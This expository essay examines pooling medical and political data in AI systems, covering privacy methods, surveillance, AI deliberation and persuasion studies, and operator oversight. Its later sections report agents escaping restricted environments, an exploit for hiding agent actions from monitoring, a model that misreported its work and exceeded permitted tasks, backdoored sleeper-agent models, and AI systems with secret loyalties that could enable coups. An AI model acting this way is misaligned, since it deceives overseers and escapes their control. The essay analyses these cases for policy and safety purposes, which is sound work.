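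A model is also much harder to check than a table. An official can see whether a table has a row describing only two patients, but nobody can tell from reading a large model's weights whether it has memorised someone's history. medConfidential therefore wants researchers to test models inside the environment and release only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. That would be safer, but doctors could not use the model outside the environment, and other countries could not test it as Denmark tested Delphi-2M.

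Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee, which researchers achieve by adding random noise to results. Take two databases, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one includes a certain patient and the other does not. A method *M* satisfies the guarantee if, for every set of possible results *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, including the patient's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so an outsider can learn very little about her from the result.

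This protection makes counts of rare events much less accurate, and rare events are the main reason for wanting a large population. To publish a count with ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. That hardly matters to a count of 30,000, but it could easily turn the 30 cases of the side effect into 15 or 45. With the weaker setting of ε = 1, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4. But if each of the 600 hospitals adds its own noise, the total has a standard deviation of about 35, which is larger than the number of cases. Cryptographic methods can avoid this by adding up the hospitals' counts without revealing any of them, so noise has to be added only once.

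Every additional answer also weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the simplest accounting method, a hundred answers at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10. At that level, one patient's presence in the data can make a result up to about 22,000 times more likely. An operator who wants to keep the guarantee has to limit the number of questions, so a government could not ask as many as it liked.

Synthetic data, meaning records of invented patients generated by a model, can help with some questions. Shmatko and colleagues trained a second version of Delphi only on histories generated by the first, and it still scored 0.74. The invented histories were no more similar to those of real people in the training data than would be expected by chance. This result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee privacy, and generating the histories still required a model trained on real records.

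On balance, researchers don't need a single store of medical data to count side effects, and they probably don't need one to train a model, though both tasks are slower and more awkward without it. The case for pooling records is stronger when researchers have to follow patients between hospitals or examine individual records to explain something unexpected. Even then, they could copy the records they need for one project into one place and delete the copy afterwards.

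### Temporary pooling in Europe

The European Union has chosen something close to this in its regulation on the European Health Data Space, which came into force in March 2025. Most of its main rules do not apply until March 2029, and some not until 2031. The regulation does not create a single European database. It will let a doctor treating a patient in one country see that patient's records from another. Each country will also have a body that grants permits to use data for specific research projects, including training AI. Permit holders will have to work in a secure environment and may take out only results that do not identify anyone.

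The regulation forbids some uses, such as advertising, setting someone's insurance premium and making decisions about job offers. Patients can opt out of research use, although a country may override this for certain public purposes. These rules address Foresight's problem more directly than security measures do, because a permit has to specify what the data will be used for. But they can't prevent patients from withholding facts, and the bodies that issue permits may be slow. There is no evidence yet of how well the system works.

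The government plans a Single Patient Record for England, which would give specialists across the NHS a full picture of a patient's history. Pulse reports that, according to official minutes, the NHS would control this record instead of family doctors, a plan the BMA's committee for family doctors opposes in principle. BMA (2026) argues that hospital staff can already view the family doctor's live record, so the government has to explain why it needs another system. This objection has some force, but viewing the family doctor's record is less useful than having it in one place with the hospital's notes.

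The NHS also plans to offer one AI triage tool, which directs patients to the right service, to every user of its app by April 2028. In a trial at one practice in Sussex, the tool reduced the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%, according to EIN Presswire's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. That figure does not measure whether the tool sent patients to the right place. If the NHS connected the tool to the Single Patient Record, a patient with a numb hand would no longer have to remember to mention her diabetes. The tool would need access only to her record.

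### Records that patients upload themselves

Commercial chatbots can also build up a large store of medical data, without a government ordering it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. At launch, users could connect medical records only in the United States, and the service was not available in the UK or the EU. Anthropic announced similar connections for Claude the same month.

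For the woman with the numb hand, such a service might be better than a national database. She could collect her records from several hospitals, ask her question and disconnect them afterwards. OpenAI promised to keep health conversations apart from other chats and not to train its main models on them. If it kept those promises, each patient's records would stay separate, even though the service would have one operator and shared weights.

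However, the separation depends on the company. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle records for them, but generally not a chatbot to which a patient sends her own records. She has to rely mostly on the company's terms, which it can change, and on consumer protection law. The store could also become very large. OpenAI said at the launch that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. If one in ten of them connected their records, the store would hold the histories of 23 million people, 46 times as many as UK Biobank.

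A company can change its owner as well as its terms. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, the DNA data of about 15 million customers was among its most valuable assets. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business for $305 million and promised to keep its privacy policies. Customers could delete their data before the sale, but they had no say in who bought the company.

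## One system holding everyone's political data

If a patient uploads her medical records to a chatbot and also asks it to explain a party's tax plan, the chatbot's operator holds both medical and political data about her. Some political data is declared, such as the petitions people sign, the parties they join and the answers they give to pollsters. In many American states, the electoral roll also lists each voter's party and the elections in which they voted. Other political data is inferred from what people said or did for other reasons.

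Suppose half of a country's voters oppose the government. A woman's conversations contain four clues, such as a complaint about rent or a question about joining a union, and each is twice as common among opponents as among supporters. If the clues are independent, the odds that she is an opponent rise from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. Real clues overlap, so the estimate should be lower. If two of the four only repeat the other two, the odds are 4:1, or 80%.

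Political views can be inferred from data that isn't about politics. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and two colleagues built a model that used only the pages American volunteers had "liked" on Facebook. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. Conversations with a chatbot probably reveal more, because people explain their reasons and admit doubts. People can't correct a wrong inference about themselves unless they know it exists.

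### What the secret ballot protects

Until 1872, British voters declared their choice in public, and printers sold poll books listing how each man had voted. A landlord could evict tenants who voted against his candidate, and a candidate who bought a vote could check that he had received it. The Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia introduced a modern secret ballot in 1856. Britain followed in 1872, and most American states between 1888 and 1896.

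The secret ballot protects voters from punishment and discourages bribery because nobody else can check how they voted. Secrecy has to be compulsory for this to work. If voters could choose to prove how they had voted, an employer could ask for the proof and treat a refusal as an admission.

A system that held data on everyone's political views would leave the ballot secret but remove much of the protection from punishment that secrecy gives voters. An official who hands out public jobs could turn away opponents without seeing their ballots if he had a good estimate of each applicant's politics. The protection against bribery would weaken less, because a voter who took a bribe could praise one candidate to her chatbot and vote for the other. Voters would also remain free to vote as they liked, and no government could be sure of the result before the count.

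In some ways a chat history reveals more than a public ballot would. A ballot records one choice every few years, whereas a chat history might show that a loyal supporter began to have doubts in March because of hospital waiting lists. Users can also choose to share their chat history. They can often download it, so an employer could ask for a copy.

This protection still partly holds, even though American campaigns buy lists that score each voter's probable party. The political scientist Eitan Hersh found in 2015 that these scores depend heavily on public records, and that campaigns know much less about voters in states that do not record party. A system that talked to everyone would fill that gap.

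### What a government could learn by listening

Collecting people's views also has benefits. If a ministry received a million comments on a planned law, reading them at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, or some 20 years of one person's full-time work. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that language models could summarise such comments cheaply, translate between languages and help people put their position into words. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue and make recommendations, typically have only 50 to 200 members. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to bring that kind of discussion to many more people while leaving the decisions to humans.

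Governments have always had to simplify public opinion to use it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as a new technology for simplifying society, like the census and the opinion survey, and notes that authoritarian states relied on surveys too. Every simplification leaves something out. If 3% of the million comments come from wheelchair users who cannot get into their polling stations, a summary of the ten most common concerns might omit the problem, even though 30,000 people raised it. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views.

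If several organisations used different models to summarise the same public comments, a reader might notice what one summary left out. If a ministry and the public both relied on one system, its operator would largely determine what they understood the comments to say. *Agora* (2026) reports a similar worry that adding language models to Polis, a platform that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, could concentrate the power to interpret those votes.

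In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI strengthens whoever uses it. A legislator who controls her own AI tool can hear from more of her constituents, but if legislators mainly use AI to write their party leaders' wishes into law, the leaders gain power. Schneier and Sanders conclude that democracies should use AI in ways that spread power out.

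### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
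2. A language model drafts a number of statements, for example 32, that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the machine uses their criticisms to write a new set.

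*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of an AI mediator with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Participants' views also moved closer together by the end. After taking in criticisms, the machine gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would give them, which is some evidence against the fear that an AI mediator would serve only the majority.

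The voting rule can decide which draft wins. Suppose three members rank three drafts A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The experiment used the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs, so A wins because three members prefer it to each alternative. A rule that gives two points for first place and one for second would choose B, by seven points to six, because nobody ranks B last. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) counts the explicit rule as an advantage, since its designers can adjust it to give minorities more weight. But if one system mediated a whole country's debates, whoever set its rule would influence all of them.

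Tessler and colleagues also found that the predicted rankings and the simulated vote did more than any other part of the machine to produce statements that people endorsed. The machine therefore succeeded largely because it could estimate what each person would accept, an ability that surveillance also requires. But a mediator does not have to know anyone's name, and its operator can delete the estimates when the discussion ends.

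*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that a machine that searches for consensus may conflict with real deliberation. On his reading, Habermas never said that discussion should aim at consensus. This seems a fair warning for questions where people need to understand a disagreement rather than settle it. Participation is another problem. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were sceptical about AI. If sceptics stay away, the machine will find common ground only among those who remain.

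### Later trials of AI-assisted deliberation

AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a contested policy. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

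Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, with fuller reasons and more respect for counterarguments. Their average quality score was 0.31 standard deviations above that of the groups that watched the video, so a typical chatbot group did better than about 62% of video groups. It was 0.27 standard deviations above that of groups that reflected alone. The improvement came mainly from groups whose members disagreed. The model that ran the chatbot also graded the discussions, so its grades might be biased towards the style of reasoning it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its grades with another model's and, for 108 messages, with human judgements, and found good agreement.

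Software can take over some of a moderator's work too. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. It manages the queue of speakers, privately encourages quiet members to speak, and can suggest arguments the group has neglected. A randomised trial in Finland compared the platform with human moderators, in person and by video. Participants' opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings, which suggests a country could hold many more such discussions without training thousands of moderators.

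Public bodies have begun to combine large consultations with small discussions. In the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents said what mattered most to them in adult social care, and 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough, then discussed the subject online, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. In California, more than 900 people affected by the Los Angeles fires used a state platform to compare 19 policy options and agree on a recovery plan. An enthusiastic opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), credits the plan with influencing decisions about building standards and burying power lines.

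All these projects required people to give up their time. A personal agent could remember its user's views and take part in hundreds of debates for her. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where agents do this. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, joins debates on a schedule and ranks the statements that other agents propose. The user can correct anything the agent has written, and a weekly email shows her an action that may have misrepresented her.

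The agents' opinions were rather alike. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison is tentative because Low and colleagues had only 33 opinions from topic interviews, but it still counts against the idea that an agent with more political data about its user automatically represents that person better, and asking the user a few questions about the issue under debate may improve representation more.

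### Searching a population for opponents

A government that wants to find its critics could use the same data. Suppose 50,000 people in a country of 50 million actively oppose the regime, and a classifier reads everyone's conversations. It correctly flags 99% of opponents and clears 99% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 opponents | 49,500 | 500 |
| 49,950,000 other people | 499,500 | 49,450,500 |
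| Total | 549,000 | 49,451,000 |

Only 9% of the people the classifier flags are real opponents, because non-opponents far outnumber opponents. If it correctly classified 90% of opponents and 90% of everyone else, it would flag about 5 million people, fewer than 1% of them opponents. A second classifier with 99% accuracy and independent errors could reduce the original list to 54,000 people, 91% of them opponents. But AI models often make the same mistakes, so a second model would probably remove fewer of the wrongly flagged people than it would if its errors were independent.

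A court that cares about individual guilt could not use such a list as proof, since it names ten innocent people for every opponent. A repressive state might accept those errors, because the list reduces the number of people to investigate from 50 million to 549,000 and misses only 500 opponents. The state can also impose penalties that take little effort, such as refusing a passport or a promotion, without investigating anyone.

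The list would also deter opposition, despite being mostly wrong. An opponent has a 99% chance of a penalty and a loyal citizen a 1% chance, so people still have a strong reason to be loyal, or at least to sound loyal. Many would become more careful about what they typed. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, although reading them was legal.

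This caution would eventually make the data worse. If critics learn to praise the government in their conversations, the classifier will miss them and the government will lose an accurate picture of public opinion. A regime could try to avoid this by keeping the search secret, but a secret search would not deter critics.

Older police states needed people to carry out surveillance. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 inhabitants, not counting its informers. People had to read the letters and write the reports, which limited how many people the Stasi could watch closely. An AI that already answers everyone's questions would remove the need for most of that labor.

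### How far AI can change people's minds

A system that knows people's opinions could also try to change them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Chatbots that tried to persuade them moved their opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by an estimated 15.9 points.

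Personal data made the model only slightly more persuasive. In some conversations the model received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and some versions also used nine facts such as age, ideology and party. Personal data increased the effect by 0.43 points on average, and by no more than 1 point with any method. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. A persuader therefore does not need everyone's political data to be effective. Years of someone's conversations might help more than a short profile, but these experiments did not test that.

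Political data could be far more useful for choosing whom to approach. Suppose a campaign can hold a million conversations, and one voter in ten is undecided. If it picks people at random, it will reach about 100,000 undecided voters. Knowing who is undecided would let it reach a million, if there are that many, which is a tenfold gain. By comparison, an extra 0.43 points on an average effect of 9.4 is a gain of about 5%.

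*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, most of whom could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
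| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21p and professional canvassers by 7p.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. It produced replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, and false claims persuaded them about as much as true ones. This is worrying because nearly 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive set-ups in the 2025 experiments were false, compared with an average of 16%.

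Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 points to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation months before an election is therefore unlikely to decide many votes. A chatbot that people consult every day could keep returning to a subject, but the experiments do not show whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect. The participants were also in paid studies, and people outside such studies may not choose to spend 15 minutes arguing about politics with a machine.

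### One slant or a thousand

Small effects on individuals can matter if they point in the same direction. Suppose voters get their political information from 1,000 sources with equal audiences, and each source has a slant that typically shifts its audience's vote by about 2 percentage points, to one side or the other. If the slants are independent, they nearly cancel out. The national vote typically shifts by 2/√1000, or about 0.06 points, which is 32,000 votes in an electorate of 50 million. If everyone relies on a single source with a 2-point slant, the shift is a million votes.

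The calculation depends on the slants being independent. By the formula used earlier for correlated judges, 1,000 sources whose slants have a correlation of 0.25 are equivalent to about four independent ones, so the typical shift would be 1 point, or 500,000 votes. If most personal agents run on a few models, giving everyone an agent from a different company may therefore offer much less protection than the same number of independent agents would.

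A single source could push people in different directions. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic models, which tend to agree with their users, strengthen extreme views. Such a chatbot might drive the two sides further apart without changing the national vote.

Equal access to the chatbot would not solve the problem either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a model's developer can decide which positions it will argue for, and so tilt a contest even when every campaign uses the same model. They also say that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with rich opponents. That depends on the developer letting both sides use the model on the same terms.

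### The National Data Center and the Privacy Act

The United States debated whether to pool citizens' records long before AI could read them. In 1965 a committee of social scientists led by the economist Richard Ruggles proposed a federal data center. Agencies held many tapes and punched cards that researchers elsewhere in government struggled to use. The next year, another group, led by the economist Carl Kaysen, endorsed the idea of a National Data Center.

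The center's supporters wanted statistics rather than files on individuals. But to study how schooling affects income, for example, the center would have had to match school and tax records for the same people. An official could then, in principle, look up one person's complete history. Congressman Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on this danger in July 1966. In 1968 a House committee urged the government to stop work on the center until it could guarantee privacy, and the center was never built.

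Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, testified at the 1966 hearings that stopping the center might not be enough. If agencies connected their separate computers by telephone line, someone with access to all of them could assemble the same file. Keeping data in separate stores offers less protection if one person or program can search them all.

Officials could also misuse scattered records. Between 1969 and 1973, a special staff at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, kept files on about 11,000 people and organisations, many of them because of their political activities. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, a few months after President Nixon resigned over Watergate. The Act generally forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record without that person's written consent. An agency may keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as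 free speech and assembly, only if a statute or the person authorises it, or if the records fall within an authorised law-enforcement activity.

The exceptions are broad. For instance, an agency can share records for a "routine use" that is compatible with the reason it collected them, and the agency itself defines those uses in a public notice. People whose rights it violates usually have to sue, often after the data has been shared.

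### Merging federal records since 2025

On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos". It required agencies to give designated officials access to all unclassified records and to allow those records to be shared and consolidated across agencies. It also called for data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud, which can require matching records across agencies. An agency that pays pensions, for example, needs to know who has died.

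Courts have reached different results, partly because different laws protect different records:

- **Social Security.** In April 2025 a judge in Maryland restricted the access of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, to Social Security records. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June while the case continued.
- **Tax.** In November 2025 a judge in Washington halted the sharing of taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities, after the IRS had disclosed about 47,000. In February 2026 an appeals court refused to block the sharing agreement in a separate case.
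- **Voter rolls.** The Justice Department sued many states for their full voter rolls. Early in 2026, judges dismissed its cases against California, Oregon and Michigan, and the department appealed. The California judge warned that centralising this information would discourage people from registering to vote.

Federal records include addresses, jobs and family ties, which an analyst could use to infer people's political views or find them at home, even though most of the records are not political. California's voter roll also lists each voter's party preference. An official who could search all these records together would have much of the power that critics of the National Data Center feared, even though there would be no single building or database for people to oppose.

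The Social Security case also shows how people given access to data for one purpose can gain the chance to use it for another. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the court that a DOGE team member at the agency had signed an agreement with a political advocacy group. The group wanted help analysing voter rolls to find fraud and overturn election results in some states. The department said it had not found evidence that the group received Social Security data.

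### Linking medical and political records

Medical records can give a government power over people whose politics it dislikes. In 1971, after Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, men working for the Nixon White House broke into his psychiatrist's office looking for material to discredit him. With a linked store, an official could have found every prominent critic with a record of addiction, psychiatric treatment or a sexually transmitted disease without a burglary.

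Political data could also affect medical care. If the system that assigns early appointments has access to patients' political views, an operator could favour supporters. This would be hard to detect, because a clinic can usually give a medical reason for any one delay. Even if nobody did it, patients who suspected it might hide their symptoms or their opinions.

Linked records also make anonymous political comments easier to trace. Suppose a woman in a city of 200,000 criticises the council in an online consultation and mentions that she is in her seventies and had a hip replaced in March. The city might have about 6,000 women of that age. If one in 1,000 of them had the operation that month, hospital records would narrow the list to about six. One more detail, such as the name of her street, would probably identify her.

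The benefits of linking the two kinds of record are small by comparison. A health ministry might want to consult patients whose hospital is due to close, but the hospital can invite them without telling the ministry who replied or what they said. Researchers who study how a policy affects health need to know who received a benefit and what happened to them, but rarely how they voted.

Courts can keep some of these records apart. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria stopped the US health department from giving immigration enforcement 20 states' data on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. In December he allowed the department to share basic details such as addresses and citizenship, but not medical information. Such an order works when two agencies hold the records and one has to send them to the other. The woman with the numb hand can create the link herself by telling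 one chatbot about her diabetes in January and asking it about a protest in March. Both conversations are then under her account, so linking them requires no transfer between agencies.

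## Central control, oversight and the risk of capture

If one chatbot holds both a person's medical and political data, that person's protection depends on who controls the company that runs the chatbot. Supporters of a single system see an advantage in regulators having only one company to supervise. Critics answer that anyone who took over that company would control the system everyone uses.

### The case for a single operator

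The oversight argument goes as follows:

1. Inspectors can examine one operator thoroughly, because its weights, logs and staff belong to one organisation.
2. If they find a fault, the operator can correct every copy at once.
3. If the operator cannot correct the fault, it can stop the whole system.
4. The operator, or a government with power over it, will use these abilities when it has good reason to.

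Tomašev and colleagues expect many agents but accept that a developer could test and correct a single general system before release. They think central oversight may be impossible in a large network of agents. They also warn of a "problem of many hands", where so many agents contribute to a harm that it is hard to say which is accountable.

Inspectors need more access to an AI system than an ordinary customer has. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. A regulator could demand full access from five operators as well as from one, but it would need more staff, and some of the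 five might be abroad.

In a pilot review of this kind in 2026, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the groups that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

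### Switching off Fable 5

The best test so far of stopping a system already in use came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", a figure that may include people who had access but never used it. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a Russian news item, reports a 90-minute deadline, while Anthropic says only that the order took effect immediately.

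One order therefore stopped every copy within days of launch. It is less clear whether this made anyone safer. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the demonstration code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this claim, though other researchers could check it. If the claim is correct, the government withdrew one product while the same ability remained available in others.

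If Fable 5 had been the only system in the world, the order would have removed the ability as well and left everyone without AI. In fact, Anthropic's other models stayed in service, so its customers had a substitute the same evening.

The case also shows how a central correction works. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days, every user had this protection. But the classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, and this affects every user too.

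Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 during the suspension, but only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. OpenAI therefore did not simply take over Anthropic's customers.

### Pauses that companies chose

In the other stoppages of 2026, the operator made the decision itself and its customers kept the models they already had.

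| What stopped | Who decided | Who lost access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | US government | All users of both models | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| Some of OpenAI's training (summer) | OpenAI | No customers | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models (September) | OpenAI | No customers | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI | Nobody outside had it yet | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 followed seven weeks later |
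| Initial training of Anthropic's next model (November) | Anthropic | No customers | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Because the pause exposed a way for agents to escape, it is good evidence that pausing can be useful, but weaker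 evidence that 11 days were enough.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, over safety concerns. In tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the day the news came out, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI seems to have lost weeks by shelving the earlier model but kept its place in the market.

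That same month, Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as calling this a very substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it. Smaller research continues during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

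These cases support the claim that operators can stop, but the evidence on whether they will is mixed, because each company chose what to pause and for how long, and its rivals kept going. A single operator would have no lead to lose, so it would give up less by pausing training than Anthropic did. But switching off a system in use would be harder. The government could suspend Fable 5 partly because other models were still available, and few governments would suspend the only system that their hospitals, banks and tax offices used. A monopolist is also under less pressure to withhold a model that misreports its work, because its customers cannot go elsewhere.

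A pause by everyone at once avoids the problem of rivals overtaking a company that pauses alone, but it can still affect competition. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' view that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. That depends on who has to slow down, because smaller companies gain on the leaders if only the leaders pause, while a law that holds everyone to the same pace keeps the leaders in their positions.

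### Whoever controls the operator

Capture means that someone takes control of an operator and uses it against the people it is supposed to serve. The captor could be an owner, a government, a few employees or an intruder. The operator of a single system can change every copy at once. This is the basis of the argument for a single system, but also of the argument against it, because whoever captures the operator controls the system everyone uses. People who depend on the system cannot easily leave when it changes, and if no other system matches it, nobody else has the means to detect or resist the change.

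*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why this could be worse than capturing a telephone company. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to carry out orders, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do that work, a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate. The paper describes three things that would make it easier for such a group to seize power: AI systems built to be loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access for a few people to the most powerful capabilities.

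Secret loyalties are a problem for the oversight argument because an inspector may not find them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An inspector who tested the models only with 2023 prompts would have seen safe code. Davidson and colleagues add that a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the models it helps to build.

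No AI-enabled coup has taken place, and no known army could yet operate without soldiers. The argument about capture concerns what someone could do after seizing control of more capable AI systems, so its strength depends on how much of the state's work those systems take over.

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) attribute the concentration to the leading laboratories' goal, which they describe as building machines that surpass people and work without them. By that measure, spending more on the machine and employing fewer people around it counts as progress, so a few engineers end up directing enormous sums. They cite Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in a single year in GPT-3, through OpenAI, which then had about 150 employees. They compare this ratio, nearly $7 million per employee, to Soviet investment per employee of the state planning agency in 1975.

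The comparison with Soviet planning shows how few people decided where the money went, but Soviet planners directed a whole economy, while OpenAI had to persuade an investor. Dozens of developers were also building language models by 2026. The pursuit of autonomous AI may have concentrated decisions inside each company, but it has not so far reduced the field to one company. Siddarth and colleagues would rather fund tools that help people work together, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project. These tools would reduce the power that anyone who seized control could gain, but they would not replace an AI that can run a laboratory.

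A government can control what an operator offers without owning it. Earlier in 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. When the model returned, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to work on shared priorities and computing for government research. At the time, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which an open conflict with the administration could have disrupted.

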